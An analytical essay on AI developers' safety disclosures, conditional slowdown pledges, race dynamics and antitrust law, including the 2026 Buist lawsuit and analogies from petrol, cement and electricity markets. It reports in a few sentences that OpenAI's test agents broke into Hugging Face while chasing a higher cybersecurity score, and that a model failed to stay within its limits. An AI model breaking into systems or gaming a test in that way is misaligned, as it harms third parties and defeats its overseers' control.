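Suppose three developers' safeguards could be scored out of 10. Two score 8, and the third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Under OpenAI's clause, each of the two careful developers could drop to just above 3, though neither has seen the other do anything wrong. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to stay stricter than the rival, so the scores would fall no further. Google DeepMind set no such limit, so a developer with its clause could match the careless rival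 or go lower, and the others could then react to that.

A developer might also misjudge its rival. Suppose one in five risky releases lacks proper safeguards, and that 90% of those look rushed, as do 30% of the rest. A developer that sees a rushed launch should then put the chance that it lacks proper safeguards at 43%. If the developer loosened its own safeguards every time, it would be wrong more often than right, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model that start price wars when nobody has cheated. A truthful report on each new model would prevent many of these mistakes. It would also make the clause easier to use against a rival that had been careless, so mandated disclosure could lead to less loosening or more, depending on how careful the other developers are.

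OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment under its clause, and there seems to be no record of one. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 comes closest to a developer loosening its rules because of its rivals. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead.

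Kaplan was talking about the general pace of the industry, which Anthropic could judge from rivals' products without reading any disclosure. SB 53 also revealed little about the change itself. It would have required Anthropic to publish the change with reasons, but the company had been publishing its policy changes since 2023.

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, includes a promise to hold back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the clause, under which OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable human work) before OpenAI does. To apply the clause, OpenAI would need to know how far ahead a rival was and how responsibly it behaved, and OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival qualified.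 It has not announced that any rival does.

### Promises to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if its closest competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner", as quoted in an article in Lawfare.

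A developer can keep a promise like this without slowing down. If every developer made the same promise, they could all keep racing while each waited for the others to slow down. The "verifiable" condition would also be hard to meet. The opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express makes a comparison with the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but not underground, where they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

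In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter came from leaders as well as staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his researchers had helped shape the letter, but he wanted government to make the decisions (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

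On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the industry to slow its progress enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers.

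Altman agreed within hours and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is the clearest example of one leading developer matching another's safety commitment, and no law required either commitment. Amodei's stated reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

Altman may have been ready to agree anyway. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, he said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the three companies began discussing a safety standards body before the essay, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with the other two for several weeks (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google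 and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Later in the autumn, the three hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). So the promise to match Anthropic may owe as much to private conversation as to anything the companies published. Such conversations are legally risky because antitrust authorities may object to competitors agreeing to slow down.

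Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied that "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would make disclosure laws less useful to rivals, because the public reports cover only released models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe the companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies agree, the models described in public reports will fall further behind the most advanced ones.

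Competitors may also distrust a call to slow down that comes from the leader, since even a sincere proposal can favour whoever makes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's later plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Competitors that suspect the leader of protecting its position have less reason to follow.

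On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary self-regulation accord at the White House. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will meet those dates.

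### Who actually paused

Some developers have stopped work without waiting for rivals. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

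In September, after further incidents, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI's rivals learned of the shelved release from the press. In all three cases OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own models.

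Anthropic's delay of its next model is a different case, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) and make it harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

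The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a slowdown is hard to verify, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Models that were ready to sell kept coming out, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more on 9 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. It also reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to areas such as safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other staff, which would be a lot of people to reassign just for show.

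Anthropic disclosed this delay under securities law, which requires a company to file a document describing its business and risks before it sells shares to the public. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic said in its filing of 26 October that it had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so rivals had more reason to believe it than they would an essay. They also had five weeks to act on it before Amodei made the announcement.

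The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. In a situation they call Trust, both players would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, so reliable news of a pause should reassure a rival. In a situation they call Subversion, the laggard would respond to news of the leader's pause by speeding up.

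Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan. Google wasn't slowing its releases to match Anthropic's delay. But it must have started work on the models long before Anthropic's filing, so their release isn't evidence that it was taking advantage of the delay.

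It is also unclear how much developers lose by holding back. Altman and Amodei both describe the loss as large. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, though, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

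### When a rival's result made a developer hurry

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek voluntarily published a model called R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, within days. Altman's post is as direct a statement as any that a rival's published result made a developer hurry, though he had already announced in mid-January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away.

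Something similar happened that November, when Google released Gemini 3, which had excellent test scores. Early in December, newspapers reported a memo in which Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Its executives said that the model had been in development for months and that the memo was not why it came out that week. According to press reports, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and some other products, so the episode is evidence that it hurried, but not that it cut precautions.

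There is less evidence about precautions. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that its tests had become more efficient. This information also came from insiders talking to a journalist. Before SB 53, a company didn't have to tell the public anything about its testing, and the law still doesn't require it to say how long the tests took.

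Models coming out within days of each other are not necessarily a sign of racing, though people often cite them as one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, both came out on 5 February 2026. Some releases will coincide by chance: if three developers each release eight models a year on random dates, about a quarter of all releases will fall within three days of a rival's. Companies may also time a launch to take attention from a competitor, without having finished the model any sooner. SB 53 can hardly cause this clustering, because a developer can wait until the day of release to publish its report, which leaves rivals no time to react.

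Amodei writes that his strategy of setting an example works better if Anthropic is ahead, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that this makes rivals race towards far more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### Developers who volunteer race intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how fast its basic training was improving, which rivals would normally have to guess. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that had begun to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, and the company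 expects further large gains in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%, and the next big gains would come at about 50%. A rival can compare this trend with its own, but only roughly, because OpenAI measured its models on private code that no rival has.

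Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they can monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI disclosed first and hoped that others would follow, the reverse of Anthropic's promise in June. None had publicly agreed by the time of the early reports. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't think different companies' scores are directly comparable.

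Outside checks can also reveal how fast a company is moving. At Anthropic's invitation, the research organisation METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated, according to the Associated Press, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to AI itself. This estimate is more reliable than the earlier survey in the Opus 4.6 system card, which reported only the opinions of 16 employees, and is therefore more useful to a competitor deciding how hard to race.

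In the race models, this kind of news can make developers cut corners when the race is close. There is no sign yet that it has done so here, but both disclosures were only weeks old in early December, and a developer that cut its testing in response would be unlikely to announce it.

### What would count as proof

To measure the effect of mandated disclosure, a researcher would have to compare developers that could see their rivals' reports with developers that couldn't. Luco could make a similar comparison in Chile because the petrol website started region by region. The different start dates of state AI laws, 2026 in California and 2027 in New York and Illinois, don't allow this comparison because every rival can read a report once a developer posts it for Californians.

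Researchers could instead compare companies that SB 53 covers with companies it doesn't. But the law's main duties fall on the largest developers, which are under the most pressure to race and would probably have behaved differently from the others even without it. There are also very few of them. If a study compared three covered developers with three uncovered ones, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three covered developers had tightened their safeguards more than any of the others, even if the law had no effect and every ordering were equally likely.

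Frameworks from before and after the law took effect in January 2026 would be easy to compare, since companies publish them and archives keep the old versions, but it would be hard to tell whether the law caused any changes. Within months, Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, over 1,200 employees signed a letter and the White House arranged an accord. Stricter frameworks at the end of 2026 could be a response to any of these. Most of the leading companies had also published frameworks before the law, so they had less left to change.

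A better approach might be to follow individual disclosures, as Krieger followed failed drugs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described training data that rewarded wrong answers. Researchers could check whether and how soon other developers began reporting tests for the same error. If developers learn from hazards that others disclose, those with similar models and training methods should report the new test sooner than the rest. To look for racing, researchers could check whether a developer shortened its testing after a rival's report showed that the two were close. But they would need to know when each developer finished training and began testing, and the laws don't require companies to publish those dates.

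Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons. Evidence will accumulate under SB 53, which requires large developers to give reasons for any major change to their frameworks. Researchers could count how often companies cite rivals' reports as a reason to tighten or loosen their rules. But companies word these reasons themselves, and one that loosened its safeguards to catch up might say the old ones were unnecessary.

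The companies' internal records would be better evidence. The German study of petrol prices was more convincing because the Cartel Office had already investigated how closely the oil companies watched each other. No comparable investigation has recorded which documents AI developers read about each other, or what their executives said in meetings to set release dates. Embedded evaluators and auditors may be able to see some of this.

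## When does antitrust law treat shared information as collusion?

A developer that reads a rival's published safety report does not break competition law. Yet four leading AI companies face a lawsuit because their leaders agreed in public that AI should advance more slowly. Courts worked out the line between lawful information sharing and collusion over a century of cases, most of them about ordinary goods such as cardboard boxes and tractors.

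### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that at least two firms agreed on something. Tacit coordination, like that of the two petrol stations, is therefore legal in the United States.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

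In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled on an exchange of prices among 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the south-eastern United States. When a competitor asked, each firm would share the latest price it had charged or quoted a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. The firms had not agreed to charge those prices. Prices had been drifting down, and the number of producers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. The Court still found a violation, because boxes were all alike and a seller that knew a rival's price would tend to match it instead of undercutting it. Three justices dissented, saying that the government had not proved any effect on prices.

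*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check whether a customer really had a cheaper offer. Stigler had noted that buyers invent such offers, and another statute let the firms give a special discount only to meet a competitor's price. The Court did not accept complying with that statute as an excuse for the calls. But it said that exchanging prices does not always harm competition and can even strengthen it, so courts should consider the industry's structure and the kind of information shared. It considered current prices the most dangerous kind. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), about oil companies that shared salary figures, an appeals court also asked how old and how specific the data were, and whether the public could see them.

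For about thirty years, firms could also rely on a guideline that the Justice Department and the FTC wrote for health care. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. Denmark's newsletter would have met the first condition and roughly the second, but it would have failed the third because it printed figures for single plants. The agencies withdrew the guideline in 2023. A Justice Department official explained that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors.

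### The British tractor exchange

Eight manufacturers made about 87% of British tractor sales in the late 1980s. Dealers had to fill in a government form to register each new tractor, and the manufacturers arranged through their trade association to receive figures from these forms. Each manufacturer could see how many tractors of each model its rivals had sold, even within a single dealer's territory. The figures did not include prices, and the European Commission did not accuse the manufacturers of fixing them.

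The Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992 anyway, and the European courts upheld its decision, with the final ruling in 1998. If a manufacturer cut its price in Norfolk to win more farmers, its rivals would soon see the extra sales and respond, so it had little reason to try. The courts accepted that openness can sharpen competition among many sellers, but in this market a few firms made nearly all the sales, and only the sellers got the figures.

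The case matters because the exchange alone was the offence. American courts usually want evidence that an exchange affected competition, or that it supported an agreement on prices. The European Commission, in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, treats an exchange of planned prices or output as harmful by nature, so it does not have to prove any effect. A single disclosure can be enough if a rival receives it without objecting. The Commission regards information as largely harmless if customers can get it as easily as competitors can. It also accepts that a public announcement is normally a firm's own decision, but warns that competitors can reach an understanding by responding to each other's announcements, much as the American airlines allegedly did with their fares.

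European law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on technical details of a system that cleans diesel exhaust and assured each other that none would try to clean it better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on technical development. The car makers held back a safeguard, and AI companies would be holding back a hazard, but both are cases of competitors deciding together how far to take a technology.

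### When a statute orders publication

A firm that publishes information because a statute requires it has not agreed on anything with its rivals. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rent control. Landlords would have broken the law by agreeing among themselves on a maximum rent, but the city had imposed one, so there was no agreement.

American courts disagree about laws that make competitors post prices and then stick to them. Washington State required beer and wine wholesalers to file prices that competitors could see and to keep them for at least 30 days. The federal appeals court for the western states struck the law down in 2008. It reasoned that an agreement among wholesalers to do the same thing would have broken the Sherman Act, and that the state enforced the prices without reviewing them. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York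 upheld a similar Connecticut law because wholesalers could obey it without agreeing on anything.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks at any time, as long as they publish major changes. The law is therefore much less vulnerable to an antitrust challenge than the beer and wine law, and a developer that complies with it runs almost no antitrust risk.

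European firms have a narrower defence, which protects them only if the law leaves them no choice. Britain collected the registration forms by law, but the tractor makers themselves had arranged to share the figures, so they could not use this defence.

Antitrust law doesn't protect customers when a statute softens competition. The Aarhus concrete producers didn't need to meet or promise each other anything, so an American plaintiff would have had no one to sue. Antitrust officials can advise legislators against such a law, as the FTC's staff did in Minnesota, but they can't prosecute firms for reading information the government publishes.

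### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) in federal court in San Francisco. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all US paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their progress and that this makes the subscriptions worth less.

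The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies that day as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false.

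In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If AI companies agreed to slow down, sincere fears about rogue AI might not help them in court.

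But the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Someone can agree with an essay without promising to do anything, as Musk did when he doubted that research would slow. The essay also set no date or amount for a slowdown. However, an agreement doesn't have to be formal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Court found an agreement because each distributor went along with the plan knowing that it depended on the others.

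The distributors had changed their terms, but it's less clear what the AI companies changed. Google and Anthropic went on releasing models that autumn, and OpenAI's pauses were a response to its own agents. Anthropic's training delay is the best example of a slowdown, but the company announced it on its own, more than two months after the suit began. The plaintiffs' better evidence may be the statement by OpenAI's Chris Lehane about the company's earlier work with Anthropic and Google. If the case gets far enough that the companies must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could find out what the three discussed.

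The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, as signs that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This is weak evidence, because a company that wanted to stay within the law would also ask where the limits were. Rivals can legally ask the government for rules, even together, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to that.

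Even if the plaintiffs proved an agreement, they would have to show how much subscribers lost, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been. The award could still be large, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each got $1 a month less value for a year, they would lose $120 million and be awarded $360 million, and any one defendant could have to pay all of it.

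SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and send them to arbitration, where a private adjudicator decides, according to Koenig (2026), *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. Consumer arbitration usually means that each customer claims alone, and few people would do that over $12. The judge refused to separate the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November. The court does not seem to have ruled by the end of that month on whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement.

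### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman supported federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Lehane also thought the companies could discuss safety without a waiver. By early October, AI companies had made a much larger request than permission to talk, asking both Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

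The phrase in the headline comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies wanted rules to keep newcomers out. A few days after the essay, he had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He has since become a vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, and his agency is investigating several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

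Other critics say a few companies would write the rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules made by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the matter. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

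The case for an exemption rests on legal uncertainty. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Companies have some reason to fear investigation even when they cooperate for the public good. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four car makers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted, though it dropped the case a few months later. Congress granted an exemption for a similar purpose in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that told each other about cyberattacks.

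Senators tried to do something like this for AI before Amodei's essay. Gold reports that they had got a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The proposal, associated with the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, does not seem to have become law.

Many antitrust specialists would rather have guidance from the agencies than a formal exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about coordinated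 slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competition. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies could trade competition for safety, they would soon be asked to trade it for other goals.

The agencies currently offer little general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Under the guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. There seems to be no final replacement, though Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering updated guidance.

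The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is the nearest model. In it, they reassured companies that they could share technical threat information, such as malware signatures. The statement didn't cover prices, output or business plans, and Mondaq warns that it may not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Guidance is also limited because it describes only what the agencies plan to do. A private plaintiff can still sue, as the subscribers in *Buist* did. Even active encouragement from the government may not protect companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up prices, and the Court replied that only Congress could have given them immunity. The White House accord of 29 September may therefore give its signatories less protection than they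 would like. Baker Botts reports that the companies promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards, and the Legal 500 column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) points out that the government offered them no immunity for doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right. Companies can probably share threat information and test methods under existing law, as Lehane and Kanter say. But they would need an act of Congress to agree on how fast to develop AI without antitrust risk.

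### Which AI disclosures look safe

The table applies these cases to things that AI developers have done or proposed. No court has yet ruled on any of them.

| What developers do | Have rivals agreed on anything? | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework and model reports that a statute requires | No | Lawful |
| Warn each other about attacks or shared training flaws | Yes, to share technical facts | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
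| Run safety tests together | Yes, on the tests | Probably lawful if each still decides when to release |
| Publish their own measures of progress | No | Probably lawful |
| Promise to slow down if rivals do | Not yet | Uncertain, because it could be an invitation to collude |
| Tell rivals privately about release dates or training plans | Perhaps | Risky, especially where there are few developers |
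| Agree on a limit to computing power or a date to start training | Yes, on output | Probably illegal without an exemption |

A conditional promise is risky because the FTC can also act against an invitation that nobody accepts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, but the FTC enforces a separate law against unfair methods of competition. It used that law against U-Haul over its appeals to Avis Budget to raise truck rental prices, including the chief executive's remarks on the 2008 earnings call. U-Haul settled in 2010 without admitting to breaking the law. Anthropic's conditional statement in June has a similar structure, but it asked rivals to join in reducing a danger to the public, and the FTC doesn't seem to have challenged it.

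In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), sugar refiners had announced their prices publicly and agreed not to depart from them. The Supreme Court objected to the agreement but left the refiners free to announce prices. The same reasoning distinguishes a safety report from an agreement on the pace of development. Each developer can publish its safety rules, read its rivals' rules, and still decide for itself whether to become stricter. If two developers promise each other not to loosen their rules or not to train a larger model before spring, each gives up that independence.

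The distinction also applies to the perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November. The scores reveal information about OpenAI's speed, but the company chose to publish them and anyone can read them. If developers agreed to Pachocki's proposal to stop at a certain score, they would be limiting output. A rule that every developer must pass a particular safety test before release is easier to defend, because courts usually judge industry safety standards under the rule of reason and a faster developer can pass the test sooner. Similarly, Vinson & Elkins, a law firm cited by Legal 500, regards joint safety tests as lawful but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation.

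Congress could impose a common pace without any of these problems. If it required every developer to wait before using a new model in research, as Amodei wants, the companies would be obeying a law, like the landlords in Berkeley. They could also lobby for that law together.

Holland & Knight note that each company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. But an organisation with staff inside three developers will know all three companies' training plans, which creates a less obvious antitrust risk. Courts have found conspiracies among competitors who never spoke to each other but exchanged assurances through a shared supplier or customer. The evaluators would need to keep each company's plans from the others and publish only what customers can also read.

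## Can disclosure inform the public without informing rivals?

Evaluators who work inside several AI companies will have to tell outsiders something useful about each one without revealing its plans to the others. Regulators in older industries have faced the same problem, and have removed firms' names, delayed publication, pooled several firms' figures, or kept the figures to themselves. Alberta's electricity market, British cement and American livestock show how much these methods hide from a few rivals who study what is published.

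### Removing the names

The Canadian province of Alberta buys its electricity in hourly auctions. Companies offer blocks of power at up to $999.99 a megawatt-hour, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest blocks first until it has enough. Every accepted block earns the price of the last one accepted. Five companies controlled about two-thirds of the capacity. Until 2017 the operator published every offer about ten minutes after each hour ended, without company names, and added the names 60 days later.

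Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found that rivals could often tell whose offers they were reading. On the first of the month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents, or in 6 plus a multiple of 9, such as 15 or 24. On the second they ended in 7, 16 or 25, and so on, with the cycle restarting every seven days. About 86% of its offers above $100 fitted this pattern. A rival that assumed every matching offer came from TransCanada would have been right 82 to 87% of the time. TransCanada dropped the pattern in August 2013, when Alberta's market monitor published its suspicion that companies were marking their offers for each other.

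A company can also reveal its identity by accident. Every block of exactly 230 megawatt-hours priced above $100 came from TransAlta, perhaps only because of the size of its plants.

Rivals seem to have used the report. Companies could change an offer until two hours before the hour began, so they could react to a published hour four hours later at the earliest. After competitors suddenly priced a lot of power above $100, Capital Power was about a third more likely than usual to do the same four hours later, and ATCO about a fifth more likely. Capital Power reacted clearly only to ATCO and TransCanada, though the difference was not statistically significant overall.

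Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimate that the report raised electricity prices by 4.2% and cost consumers about 1.14 billion Canadian dollars from 2010 to 2015. They recalculated each hour's price as if companies had not changed their offer prices after the last report they could use. Two of the three worked for the market monitor, which had asked for the report to end. Brown and colleagues criticize this kind of calculation because a company that knew it couldn't revise its offer might have made a different one to begin with. Some of the late changes were probably responses to other news, such as a power station breaking down.

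Alberta's utilities regulator ordered an end to the report in May 2017. It concluded that the report had helped companies raise prices in some conditions, but that the evidence didn't show coordination in any specific instance. A company could profit from the report without coordinating. If it saw that its rivals' cheapest high-priced block was at $700, it could move its own block from $30 to $699 and still sell before that block.

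Anonymous reports about AI incidents would probably be easier to trace than electricity offers. After July 2026, anyone could recognise a report about agents that broke into a company hosting AI models, even without a name. Even a vaguer report would contain clues, such as the type of product or the words a company uses for its tests, and rivals could have their models compare it with published system cards. Leaving out names would keep more from the public than from rivals, because customers couldn't tell which company to avoid.

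### Waiting before publishing

Alberta's operator still publishes named offers after 60 days. Olmstead and colleagues think the offers are by then too old to affect what companies do, though they say the question needs research. The consultancy CRA (2023) supported the same delay in Alberta's market for backup capacity. Largely the same companies sell in both markets, so they could have used fresh data from one market to send each other signals in the other.

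However, old data can help companies interpret new data. A company that guessed which anonymous offers were TransCanada's could check its guess 60 days later, then interpret the next anonymous report with more confidence. Delay also did little to protect Danish builders, since concrete prices jumped even though the published figures were three months old.

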